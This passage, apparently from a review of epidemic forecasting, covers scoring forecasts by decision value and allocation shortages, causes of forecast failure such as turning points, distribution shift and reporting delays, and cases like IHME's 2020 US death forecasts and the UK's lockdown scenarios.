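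Marshall and colleagues tried the score on a neural network's forecasts of COVID-19 bed use at 42 Maryland hospitals. They estimated how many beds each hospital typically added or removed in a day, and multiplied this by the number of days until the forecast date. Forecasts two weeks ahead were less certain than those two days ahead but generally scored better, because the hospitals had more time to correct a mistake. This result depends on the assumption that a hospital can keep adding beds at its usual daily rate for two weeks.

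From May 2021 to May 2022, the US COVID-19 hub ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts of state hospitalisations were much less useful during surges and declines, when hospitals most need them. The pattern was similar across states.

The cap makes the score easy to compare between large and small hospitals, but it can reward a misleading forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of 50 patients, a 30% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 150, and the hospital can absorb an error of 20. The median is 100, but forecasting 50 has a better expected score (0.6 compared with 0.7) because it is more likely to be exactly right. Marshall and colleagues therefore recommend the score only for reviewing past forecasts, not for competitions. The score also treats overestimates and underestimates the same, so a hospital where shortages are worse than empty beds needs the cost-loss rule too.

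### Scoring a forecast by how it divides supplies

Gerding and colleagues score a forecast by the shortages that would have followed if an agency had used it to divide a fixed stock of ventilators among places. If the forecast is right, the best division gives every place the same chance of having enough.

In the simplest example, a forecast gives two towns average needs of 1 and 4 units, with uncertainty proportional to each average. If 10 units are available, the best split is 2 and 8, which gives each town an 86% chance of having enough. If the towns then need 1 and 10, the second town is 2 units short, but 1 unit of that shortage was unavoidable because the total need was 11. The allocation score is the avoidable shortage, which is 1 here, and lower scores are better. A forecast of average needs of 2 and 8 would have led to the same split and score, because the split depends only on the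 towns' relative forecast needs.

The researchers applied this to two-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 admissions during the first Omicron wave. They used an imaginary stock of 15,000 units to be divided among the states and Washington, DC. For 3 January 2022, the JHUAPL-Bucky model had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Following its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. The CU-select model produced the best allocation because, although its forecasts were generally too low, they were more accurate about which states would need the most.

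Over 13 weeks, the two rankings were more alike, with the same four models at the top. The comparison with simpler methods is more sobering:

| Way of dividing the stock | Average avoidable shortage |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 hub ensemble | 389 |
| In proportion to population | 464 |
| CU-select, the best individual team's model | 502 |
| Baseline model | 594 |

Only the hub's main ensemble did better than dividing the stock in proportion to population, which requires no forecast. An agency that switched from a population formula to a single team's model could have allocated its stock less well, even if the model predicted admissions better than the baseline.

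The researchers studied only one wave and assumed that each admission needed one unit. They also chose the score after the teams had submitted their forecasts, so no team had tried to do well on it. They suggest that a hub announce the score in advance and ask teams to submit how they would divide the resources. The method suits ventilators and beds, which are used for people who are already ill, but not vaccines, because vaccines change how many people become ill later.

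### What the calculation leaves out

Gerlee and colleagues accept that nobody can find an exact cost-loss ratio for a severe flu season, but think that officials can estimate a range. Suppose the hospital's managers can agree only that a surge would cause a loss of between $500,000 and $4,000,000. The threshold for opening the ward then lies between 5% and 40%. A forecast of 50% justifies opening it for any loss in that range, while a forecast of 3% justifies it for none. The managers need to settle their disagreement only if the forecast falls between 5% and 40%.

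The same calculation can show how large a loss a decision implies. A hospital that opens the ward at a 10% risk is treating the loss as at least $2,000,000. Stating this figure lets others challenge it.

A single ratio also doesn't show who bears the losses. If only $400,000 of the loss falls on the hospital's own budget and patients bear the rest, the hospital would save money by waiting until the risk reached 50%, although the threshold is 20% when everyone's losses are counted. Opening the ward may also mean postponing operations for other patients, who get none of the benefit. The allocation score has a similar weakness, because it counts every unmet need equally, however poor or isolated the place. Bajrai and Azhar (2026), in *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action*, argue that officials should consider who receives protection and who bears the burden when they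 set a threshold, and should start cheap preparations earlier where people are more vulnerable.

Most actions prevent only part of the loss. If the ward would prevent a share e of it, the rule becomes:

p > C / (e × L)

On these figures, a ward that prevents half the loss has a threshold of 40%, and one that prevents a fifth or less is never worth opening. *Signalling disease outbreaks* (Stahl, Butenschön and colleagues, 2015) modelled a dengue warning system in Brazil that detected 57% of outbreaks. The system was worthwhile in 25 of 27 states if the response had a 70% chance of preventing an outbreak, in 22 at 50%, and in only eight at 30%. The warnings were equally accurate in all three cases, so an agency may gain more from improving its response than its forecast.

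Some actions are useful even if the forecast event never happens. Bajrai and Azhar's examples are checking essential stocks and updating clinical guidance, which can begin on weak evidence. They would require stronger and more local evidence for costly or disruptive measures.

Repeated decisions complicate the rule further. If the hospital opens the ward every time a well-calibrated forecast gives a 25% chance of a surge, about three in four openings won't be followed by one. The policy still saves money on average, but staff may stop responding to the alarms. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* describes a framework for weather warnings that includes compounding losses and declining trust after repeated false alarms. A small hospital that couldn't survive a $1,000,000 loss might also sensibly open the ward at a forecast chance below 20%,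 just as people buy insurance.

The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the risk is 30%, next week's forecast will show for certain whether the surge is coming, and the hospital could spend $300,000 then to open the ward in time. Waiting would cost an average of $90,000 (30% of $300,000), compared with $200,000 for opening now. If next week would be too late, the hospital should open the ward today.

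### Who should set the threshold, and when

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a surge, but they have no special authority to decide how much a cancelled operation or an avoidable death should count. The officials responsible for the budget and the patients should set the threshold for action, with advice from clinicians, economists and the people who would bear the costs. In slides on forecast evaluation, Bilinski (2025) separates the prediction from the user's objectives and places the threshold between the forecast and the recommendation.

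Modellers often set alarm thresholds from statistics alone. *Advancing outbreak detection*, a 2026 study of machine-learning dengue forecasts in the Philippines, sets its threshold at the top of an 85% prediction interval. That threshold depends on the size of the model's errors, not the cost of a response, so it would be the same for a leaflet as for a citywide spraying campaign.

The probability chosen as a trigger can decide whether a city is classed as high-risk. A prototype dengue system for Brazil put Recife in the high-risk category because the model gave it a 19% probability of high risk and the trigger was 18%. The developers had chosen the trigger by how well it separated risk categories in the past. *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system* recommends that public-health services instead weigh the consequences of false alarms against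 those of missed outbreaks.

Many agencies will need help deciding when a forecast justifies action. California's health department added health economics to its disease modelling in 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* (2026). *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) calls for modellers to work inside response teams and to develop measures of forecast quality with decision-makers.

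Officials should agree on the threshold before the forecast arrives. Once they have seen a 19% risk, they can choose a threshold that supports the decision they already prefer, such as 18% if they want to open the ward or 20% if they don't. Agreeing early also leaves time to arrange staff and money, and lets evaluators calculate afterwards how useful the forecast was for the decision.

The agreement should specify the event, the forecast to use, the probability that triggers action and the action itself. It also needs a review date, because costs and capacity change, as happened in Austin when hospitals had fewer intensive-care beds to spare. Deciding in advance how the threshold will change with the number of staffed beds would make revisions easier to explain.

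## When forecasts fail, and the signs of it

A carefully chosen threshold doesn't protect a hospital if the forecast probability is badly wrong. Several common causes of large errors leave signs an analyst can see before the final counts arrive.

### Turning points

Many statistical and machine-learning models forecast mainly by extending recent trends, which give little warning of turning points, when an epidemic starts to rise, peaks or starts to fall. Epidemics peak because people become immune or change their behaviour. A model that uses only weekly admissions can't detect these changes until growth in admissions has begun to slow.

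Combining models into an ensemble doesn't solve the problem. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, most ensembles predict too little flu during steep rises and too much during steep falls, especially when the timing of the peak is uncertain.

In 2022–23, national flu admissions rose steeply through October and November, peaked at 26,600 a week in early December and fell to about 3,000 by the end of January. Over the season, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained 86% of the reported counts. In the worst week, in late November, they contained 29%, the counts for about 15 of the 52 jurisdictions. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest weekly coverage was 15%. Coverage reached 100% in other weeks, so the season's average doesn't show that the intervals were nearly useless for part of the season.

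While admissions were rising and peaking that winter, only one model's 95% prediction intervals continued to contain more than 80% of the observed values, and that model relied on human judgement. It had too few forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation, so the result is a reason to test human forecasters at turning points but doesn't prove that they do better.

The following season's timing and intensity were within the pre-pandemic range, but the ensemble again performed poorly at the same stages. CDC found that the ensemble's 50% national interval missed both the rise in November 2023 and the fall in January 2024. A well-calibrated 50% interval misses half the time, so two misses would mean little if they did not fit this pattern. Coverage across the models was also lowest for 30 December, when admissions peaked.

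The winter of 2025–26 brought a faster rise. The figures below come from ContagionLive (2026), CDC and Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions dip* (2026).

| Week ending | Reported US flu admissions | Change from previous week |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2025 | 9,944 | |
| 20 December 2025 | about 19,000 | about +90% |
| 27 December 2025 | 33,301 | about +75% |
| 3 January 2026 | nearly 40,000 | about +20% |
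| 10 January 2026 | 27,428 | about −30% |

The forecast of 10 December, which was too low for the week ending 27 December, used data that stopped just before this climb. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) used data up to the week with the highest count in the table. It described the coming trend as stable or uncertain and gave a range of 18,100 to 64,300 for the week ending 24 January. The top of that range was about 60% above the highest count so far, and admissions fell by nearly a third the next week. By then CDC had added a warning that forecasts had become less accurate during the rise, which was useful but too late for anyone who had relied on the December forecast.

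Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, tried to correct the tendency to overshoot peaks. They multiplied a model's forecast by a factor between 0 and 1:

adjusted forecast = original forecast × e^(−θ × total predicted admissions)

The factor imitates how an epidemic runs out of people to infect. If θ is 0.0005 and the model predicts 900 admissions over the whole period, the factor is 0.64, and a forecast of 400 for one week becomes about 255. The researchers chose the θ that would have most improved the model's earlier forecasts.

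In tests on past data with three simple statistical methods, the correction cut the average error in forecasts of COVID-19 admissions by about 10% overall and 21% during the first Omicron wave. For flu, it cut the error by about 20% overall and 25% from November 2022 to March 2023. Applied to the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, it improved the weighted interval score (WIS) by 5% overall and 10% before and during peaks.

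In a simulated epidemic, however, θ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so the correction couldn't have helped before then. The correction also only lowers forecasts, so it would have increased the error in December 2025, when the ensemble's forecasts were already too low.

Slowing growth is the sign to look for before a peak. In the table above, the weekly rise shrank from about 75% to 20% before admissions fell. But one slower week over the holidays is weak evidence, and the same slowdown could have come before a plateau. At the start of a wave, the sign is a run of counts near or above the top of the prediction intervals, particularly in many states at once.

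### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change in the world or the data that invalidates the patterns a model learned. Suppose a model has learned that 100 reported infections lead to 5 hospital admissions, but a milder variant leads to only 2. After 10,000 reported infections, the model predicts 500 admissions, but only 200 people are admitted. Mechanistic models have the same weakness if their equations use an outdated transmission rate or severity.

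COVID-19 changed in this way several times. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024), Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases from 26 models, made between July 2020 and December 2021. The models included mechanistic, statistical and machine-learning designs, as well as ensembles.

Most of the models were badly overconfident. Only one model's 95% intervals contained the actual outcome at least 90% of the time at national, state and county level, and the lowest figure for any model was 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time at any of these levels. The share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals dropped below 50% as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves.

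Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline on state forecasts, and 11 did on national ones. Even when cases were rising or falling, the baseline's flat forecast scored better than most teams' forecasts because its prediction intervals were wider.

CDC began publishing the hub's ensemble forecasts of cases in August 2020 and stopped in December 2021, after repeated periods of low coverage. The last set, posted early in the Omicron wave, had the worst WIS of the whole period, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval even one week ahead. Stopping was reasonable because the intervals gave readers false confidence at the most dangerous moments. Lopez and colleagues, some of whom worked at CDC, still think case forecasts can be helpful alongside other indicators.

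These results don't show how much of the error came from distribution shift, because cases also rose and fell quickly, which is hard to forecast even when nothing else changes. Omicron is the clearest example of a shift, since it was replacing the variant that had caused the cases in the recent data. Behaviour was changing too, but only three of the 26 models assumed it would change during the forecast period.

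The most accurate model, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models using weights that its developers chose by hand each week. It was also the one with coverage of at least 90% at every level. But its developers stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record doesn't show that machine learning can cope with a new variant.

The pandemic also disrupted flu seasons. In 2021–22 the United States had one wave from November to January and another from February to June. A model trained on the usual seasonal pattern would have forecast that flu would be disappearing by April, when activity was close to its highest. The next season peaked in early December, which is unusually early.

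One remedy is to give the model information about the cause of the shift. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes a deep-learning model that uses the share of infections caused by each variant, along with data on travel, climate and other factors. Over a one-year evaluation, it consistently beat the CDC's ensemble, especially three and four weeks ahead. A health department would get the same benefit only if its laboratories identified variants quickly enough.

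An analyst should watch ratios that are normally steady, such as admissions per reported case. Laboratory findings can give an earlier warning. In late December 2025, CDC reported that about 90% of the H3N2 flu viruses it had sequenced that season belonged to one subclade, K. In a separate test, antibodies against a vaccine-like virus recognised only 3 of 59 H3N2 viruses well. These findings were a reason to expect that recent seasons might be a poor guide, though they don't prove that the new subclade caused the low forecast that month.

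### Misleading inputs

Some models use indirect signs of disease, such as web searches, because they arrive sooner than medical reports. These signs can change for reasons unrelated to infection.

The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. It estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness one to two weeks before CDC published its figures, so it was a nowcast rather than a forecast. Google fitted a simple statistical model to the past relationship between the frequency of 45 search queries and CDC's data. The model had no equations for how flu spreads.

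Google Flu Trends failed at two critical times. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it missed the first US wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) describe in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* how Google updated the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic. In 2012–13, the updated model put the peak three weeks late and at one point gave more than double CDC's figure. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

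One explanation is that the original model was overfitted, meaning it had learned coincidences. Google's engineers had searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched just 1,152 data points. Some terms matched only because they were popular in winter. The engineers removed searches about high-school basketball but may have missed others like them. This would explain why the model missed a pandemic wave that came outside the usual flu season.

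Alarming news coverage, which many people blamed for the 2012–13 error, may have contributed by leading healthy people to search for flu, but it can't explain two years of overestimates.

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have produced more flu-related searches from the same amount of illness. The dates fit, and searches about flu treatments tracked the model's errors closely. But Google never published the 45 queries, so outsiders couldn't test this explanation directly.

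In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue that critics had made the errors in Google's estimates look worse than they were. Most earlier studies used CDC's final figures and ignored reporting delays. Officials at the time had only CDC's first release, which was based on incomplete reports and contained its own errors. Excluding the 2012–13 season, Google's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of CDC's first release, which makes its typical error about 1.6 times as large. In 2012–13, its mean squared error was 33 times as large and its typical error nearly six times. Kandula and Shaman's argument is convincing for ordinary seasons but not for 2012–13.

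They also showed that Google could have avoided much of the error. Each week they used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to correct Google's latest estimate, based on Google's recent estimates and CDC's figures for the previous three weeks. This reduced the squared error by 44% across four seasons, to below that of CDC's first release, and the corrected estimate would have been available at least a week earlier. The reduction for 2012–13 was 80%, but the remaining error would still be more than six times the error in CDC's first release.

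Adding the corrected estimates to a simple forecasting model reduced the error of its forecasts one to four weeks ahead in all but two regions. Kandula and Shaman designed the correction years after the failure, when they knew what had gone wrong. Their result is still good evidence that search data can supplement medical reports, the role Google originally proposed for the tool. Google stopped publishing its own estimates in 2015 and gave no reason.

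The errors kept going in the same direction, which was the main sign of trouble. An unbiased estimate should be too high about half the time, so anyone comparing Google's figures with the CDC's as they came out could have noticed the problem within months.

Medical data can mislead in a similar way. Suppose clinics have 1,000 visits in a normal week, and 50 of them (5%) are for flu-like illness. In a holiday week people postpone check-ups, and total visits fall to 650. If 50 people still come with flu-like illness, the share rises to 7.7% although no more people are ill. CDC warned that this may explain part of the rise to 8.2% in the last full week of December 2025. Admissions were also rising steeply, so most of that winter's wave was real. Checking the number of patients as well as the percentage is an easy way to catch the error.

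### Late and changing data

Recent counts are usually too low because some reports haven't arrived. This can make a growing epidemic look flat. In the invented example below, admissions grow by 20% a week.

| | Three weeks ago | Two weeks ago | Last week | This week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True admissions | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 |
| Share reported so far | 100% | 98% | 88% | 72% |
| Admissions on the chart | 100 | 118 | 127 | 125 |

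A model that treats the charted counts as complete will predict about 125 admissions three weeks from now. If growth continues, the true number will be about 300. Adding data from more hospitals or using a better algorithm won't fix this unless the model also accounts for the missing reports.

FluSurv-NET, CDC's flu surveillance network in 14 states, provided a real example in December 2025. CDC reported 8.4 hospitalisations per 100,000 people for the week ending 27 December, up 11% from 7.6 the week before. But late reports had already raised the previous week's figure from 6.2, the rate ContagionLive had reported. Comparing each week's initial figure gives an increase of 35%. By late January, CDC had revised the 8.4 to 12.8. The forecasts predict admissions from a different reporting system, so this revision doesn't explain why they were too low, but anyone using the network's rate to check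 them would have been falsely reassured.

A nowcast can correct for the delay. For the week ending 24 January 2026, the network's reported rate was 2.4, but CDC estimated that the complete rate would be between 3.1 and 4.4.

Changes in who reports can be just as misleading. If 100 hospitals admit 10 flu patients each and 30 of them stop reporting, the total falls from 1,000 to 700 with no change in the epidemic. If admissions then rise by 20% everywhere, the reported total is 840, which is still below 1,000. In February 2022, flu reporting became mandatory for US hospitals, and reported admissions increased partly because more hospitals were reporting and partly because flu was increasing. The FluSight evaluators therefore left out forecasts from before 21 February.

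A fall in testing has a similar effect on case counts. If 2,000 tests find 200 infections one week and 1,000 tests find 150 the next, reported cases have fallen by a quarter while the share of positive tests has risen from 10% to 15%. The higher share shows that the drop in cases is poor evidence of a decline in infections, but it doesn't prove that infections are rising, because clinics may be testing only the sickest patients. Home testing made trends in infections harder to judge during COVID-19 because many results never reached a health department.

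Analysts can look for these problems by tracking how many hospitals reported, comparing totals for the same hospitals each week, and saving every version of the data to see how much recent weeks usually change. When CDC issued its forecast of 10 December 2025, there were 29 states in which fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data. The incomplete data were a reason to distrust the latest point on the chart, whether or not they contributed to the forecast's error.

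Some failures have causes other than bad data. The FluSight ensemble's coverage fell to 29% in 2022–23, yet 83% of the revisions to weekly state and territory counts changed them by fewer than 10 admissions. This evidence is weaker for small states, where 10 admissions may be a large share of the total. The evidence on COVID-19 is stronger, because Lopez and colleagues got essentially the same results when they excluded the weeks whose counts had later changed.

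### When people react to the forecast

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model predicts 300 admissions a week, officials respond by closing bars and asking people to stay at home, and admissions reach only 180. The forecast was too high, but it may have been a good estimate of what would have happened if nobody had acted. A reassuring forecast can turn out too low if it leads people to take fewer precautions and more of them fall ill.

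This makes scoring difficult, because nobody can observe the epidemic that would have happened without the response. A rival model that predicted 180 would get a perfect score even if it had underestimated the virus. If agencies reward only low error, modellers may also learn that an alarming forecast lowers their ranking when it prompts action.

Part of the solution is to state whether a number is a forecast or a scenario projection. A forecast should allow for everything that might happen, including new restrictions. If a modeller thinks there is a 50% chance that officials will close bars, the forecast should give substantial probability to the lower numbers expected after a closure. An estimate of what would happen without new restrictions is a scenario projection, and evaluators shouldn't score it as a forecast if restrictions followed. They can rerun the model with the restrictions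 that officials imposed, but this tests the model's assumptions, not the original forecast.

Modellers shouldn't use people's reactions to excuse every miss, especially after projections that misled policy. Four checks help to decide whether the explanation is plausible:

- **Whether the action could affect infections.** Hiring nurses or opening beds doesn't change how many people catch flu, so it can't explain an error in a forecast of admissions.
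- **The direction of the error.** A cautious response can explain why admissions were lower than predicted. It can't explain December 2025, when they were higher.
- **The timing.** Infections take 11 to 12 days to become COVID-19 admissions, by the estimate from Austin, so restrictions that began on Monday can't explain a missed forecast for the same week.
- **What happened elsewhere.** If the model overshot by as much in places that took no action, the fault is probably in the model.

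Austin's forecasts of intensive-care demand pass the second check. But COVID-19 case forecasts across the United States also tended to be too high when cases were falling, so some of Austin's error could have come from a model that was slow to follow the decline.

An analyst can prepare for this problem by recording the restrictions in force on the forecast date, any changes to them assumed in the forecast, and when officials and the public saw it. A sudden change in travel or shop visits soon after publication would suggest that people were reacting to the forecast, although they may have been reacting to news of rising cases instead.

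### Horizon, population and local data

Forecasts become less reliable as they reach further ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* gives the share of reported counts that fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals:

| Season | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| 2022–23 | 86% | 82% | 79% | 78% |

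The central estimate normally gets less accurate further ahead, but coverage should stay at 95% if the intervals widen enough. One model, the UMass trends ensemble, had coverage between 96% and 98% at every range in 2021–22. Its relative WIS was 0.85, slightly worse than the FluSight ensemble's 0.82, so it achieved better coverage with little loss of accuracy. For most other models, a hospital planning four weeks ahead should leave more room for error than the published interval does.

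Small populations are also harder to forecast. If four admissions are expected in a county in a week, chance alone will typically move the count by about two, or 50%. If 400 are expected in a state, chance will typically move it by about 20, or 5%. These figures assume that people fall ill independently. Real outbreaks vary more because one infected person can infect a whole nursing home.

Most COVID-19 case models had a smaller advantage over the baseline in small counties than in large ones, and a smaller advantage in states than in the nation as a whole. The hub's ensemble was an exception, with a similar relative WIS at every level. Google Flu Trends also had larger errors in states than in the regions that contained them, and its errors tended to be larger in states with smaller populations. Kandula and Shaman suggest that Google may have had too few searches to work with in those states.

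Forecast accuracy also varies by jurisdiction. In 2022–23 the FluSight ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every jurisdiction, but in 2021–22 it did worse in five of the 52. Individual models varied far more, and the worst state result in each season was a WIS more than 12 times the baseline's. A state health department should therefore check how a model has performed in its own state, since a model with a good national average may have done very poorly there.

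Good local data can offset some of these problems, particularly if they include an earlier sign of the outcome. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States and of hospital admissions in France were generally more reliable than forecasts of US cases. Lopez and colleagues point out that the death and admission forecasts usually drew on local case reports, whereas case forecasters had no comparable early signal. A county with prompt, complete reports of infections may therefore get a more useful forecast of admissions than a larger county where hospitals report late.

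## Cases in which projections misled policy

Projections can mislead policy through three different errors, though critics tend to call them all bad modelling. The first is relying on a bad forecast, in which modellers say what will happen and are wrong by more than their stated uncertainty allows. A better model fixes only this error. The second is reading a scenario, which describes what would happen under certain assumptions, as a forecast that holds without them. The third is misusing a sound forecast, for example by planning for its central estimate and ignoring its range.

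| Case | Kind of model | Main error | Evidence that it affected a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHME's US death forecasts, spring 2020 | Curve fit | Bad forecast | Officials cited it when they extended distancing guidelines |
| India's "supermodel", 2020–21 | Mechanistic | Bad forecast | No direct link to a decision |
| UK worst-case scenarios, autumn 2020 | Mechanistic | Scenario read as a forecast | Ministers used them in public to justify a lockdown |
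| UK Omicron scenarios, December 2021 | Mechanistic | Scenario read as a forecast, mainly in public debate | England added no restrictions |
| CDC's Ebola projection, 2014 | Mechanistic | Disputed | Some credit it with speeding up the response |
| California's intensive-care projections, 2021 | Not fully disclosed | Unclear | State rules made reopening depend on them |

### IHME's forecasts of US deaths

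In late March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital demand for every US state. *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* (Murray, 2020) projected 81,114 US deaths over the next four months, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106, and a peak in hospital demand in the second week of April.

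The model was a curve fit, with no equations for how the virus spreads. It borrowed the shape of the death curve in Wuhan, according to a summary by Indiana CTSI, a medical research institute, and adjusted it for each state's age distribution and the timing of its distancing measures. The curve for cumulative deaths was:

cumulative deaths = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the final death toll, β is the day when daily deaths peak, α sets how steeply they rise, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. With this formula, predicted daily deaths always follow a symmetrical bell curve, so they fall as fast as they rose and half of them come after the peak. If the actual decline takes twice as long as the rise, the deaths after the peak double and the total is 50% higher than predicted.

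In mid-April 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) forecast about 60,000 US COVID-19 deaths by early August. The country passed that number before the end of April. Deaths fell slowly after their April peak, and the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* identifies slow declines and resurgences as patterns the method could not capture well. In early May, IHME added a mechanistic model and raised its forecast to about 134,000 deaths.

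IHME explained the increase partly by people moving around more and states lifting restrictions. The earlier forecasts had assumed that existing distancing measures would stay and that states would add any missing ones within 21 days. This is a fair defence of the forecasts for the summer, but it can't explain the miss in April, because the first states began to reopen only in the last third of the month and deaths typically follow infection by about three weeks or more.

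The original March forecast did better than its successors. By late July the United States had reported nearly 150,000 deaths, which was inside the forecast's interval but close to the top. Anyone who remembered only the figure of 81,114, rather than preparing for the whole range, was badly misled. The forecast's success was partly luck, since the interval allowed for neither early reopening nor a second wave.

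Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's coronavirus response, cited IHME's work at briefings in late March, when the administration extended its distancing guidelines to the end of April. The forecast supported that decision, but she had other models too, so it is unclear whether the forecast caused it. The low figures in April may also have encouraged states to reopen early, which is a more worrying possibility. Governors had strong economic and political reasons to reopen anyway, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the forecasts influenced them.

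### India's supermodel before the second wave

India's government set up a committee in June 2020 to produce a national "supermodel" of COVID-19, a mechanistic model that counted undetected infections separately from reported ones. In October 2020 the committee concluded that the country was past its peak. In late February 2021 one member, Manindra Agrawal, said in an interview that the model suggested about 500,000 more cases over the next ten weeks, according to The Wire's *Official Covid projections were toppled by virus variants*. By early May India was reporting about 400,000 cases a day.

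Much of the problem was an assumption about past infections. The model estimated that India had 60 to 65 undetected infections for each of its roughly 7.5 million reported cases, as Scroll.in's *Expert Covid committee's supermodel flounders as second wave surges* explains. A national antibody survey had put the number at 26 to 32. In a population of about 1.38 billion, the model's ratio means that 33–36% of Indians had already had the virus, compared with 15–18% under the survey's ratio.

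This difference can determine whether an epidemic grows or shrinks. Suppose that, with precautions, each infected person would infect 1.5 others if nobody were immune. If 35% of people are immune, each case leads to 1.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.98 new ones, and the epidemic slowly dies out. If 17% are immune, each case leads to 1.5 × 0.83 ≈ 1.25 new ones, and the epidemic keeps growing. A more transmissible variant would raise both numbers. The Wire reports that the government's own genome-sequencing panel had warned about new variants.

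Gautam Menon, a disease modeller at Ashoka University, had criticised the supermodel since October 2020, according to Open Magazine's *‘Indian super model to predict Covid spread lacked clarity’*. In Down To Earth's *‘SUTRA modellers’ claim of India reaching herd immunity last September was wrong’*, he also argued that its developers underrated epidemiology. Critics complained that the committee had no epidemiologists or virologists, though The Wire's list of seven members includes Gagandeep Kang, well known for her work on viruses and vaccines.

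The press often calls the failed model SUTRA, but the Institute of Actuaries of India (2022) states that SUTRA came after the committee's chair, M. Vidyasagar, had finished that assignment in November 2020. To decide which model failed, an evaluator would need the dated version of the model behind each statement.

Vidyasagar replied that the modellers did warn the government, with informal advice from the first week of March and a formal warning on 2 April, according to Madhyamam's *PM was warned about COVID's re-emergence in March*. They expected a peak in mid-May. Reported cases peaked in early May, so on this account the second forecast was useful, though late. Scroll.in's *Coronavirus* reports his claim that some government plans would have taken three or four months, and that the committee replied there was no time for them.

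It is harder to show that officials relied on the reassuring forecast. On 7 March 2021 the health minister, Harsh Vardhan, said that India was in the endgame of the pandemic. His statement was consistent with the February forecast, but case counts had been falling for months, which also suggested that the pandemic was ending. If Vidyasagar's dates are right, both the bad forecast and the slow response to a later, better one harmed India.

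### The UK's second lockdown

British ministers received most of their COVID-19 modelling from SPI-M-O, a committee of academic and government modellers that reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Its work included reasonable worst-case scenarios, which describe the worst that could realistically happen so that hospitals and other services can prepare.

SPI-M-O's *Reasonable worst case planning scenario*, from July 2020, relies on specific assumptions. Infections double every two weeks throughout November. The government then halves contacts outside the household from pre-pandemic levels but keeps schools open, and these measures last until the end of March. The document warns planners about relying on this scenario alone, since others could be just as bad in different ways.

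On 31 October 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second lockdown for England. In the *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, he warned that deaths could reach several thousand a day without action, and a chart shown at the same press conference included a scenario in which deaths peaked at about 4,000 a day. Within two days the Daily Mail reported that this figure might be five times too high and was already out of date.

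Comparing the 4,000 with the number who later died is unfair, because the scenario assumed no new measures and the country then had two lockdowns. The complaint that the curve was out of date is stronger. A scenario's early figures can be checked against reported deaths, and if they are already too high before any new measures begin, the assumptions need revising. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs three days later that he had presented the chart as a scenario from a few weeks earlier and regretted it if this had not come across.

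Hallett (2025) finds in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios. People often treated scenarios as forecasts, and when the "predictions" did not come true, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers.

Vallance's private notes describe Johnson struggling with doubling times and with the difference between relative and absolute risk. A minister who doesn't understand doubling times can't see why a small number of admissions today might justify a lockdown. But the notes were one tired adviser's venting, and Vallance himself told the Inquiry that Johnson's difficulty with such concepts was not necessarily unique. Helen MacNamara, then the second most senior official in the Cabinet Office, said that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

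Hallett also describes faults on the scientists' side and in the system that connected them to ministers:

- SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view and left out minority opinions. They stated how confident the scientists were only occasionally, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, accepted that they should have done so from the beginning.
- Departments sent vague or badly worded requests, sometimes directly to subgroups and with almost impossible deadlines.
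- Modellers seldom learned what ministers had done with their work, so they had little chance to correct a misreading.
- Politicians asked questions that no model could answer, according to Matthew Keeling of the University of Warwick, who added that modellers struggled to explain the uncertainties.

SPI-M-O tried to clear up misunderstandings by writing explanatory documents, sending two of its modellers to work part-time in the government's COVID-19 taskforce and, from January 2021, having its co-chair, Angela McLean, attend the taskforce's meetings to answer questions. The misunderstandings persisted. Hallett calls for ministers and officials, including those who handle communications, to take a short training module on modelling at the start of an emergency. This is sensible, but the Inquiry offers no trial showing that such training works, and it would be better to test it before an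 emergency.

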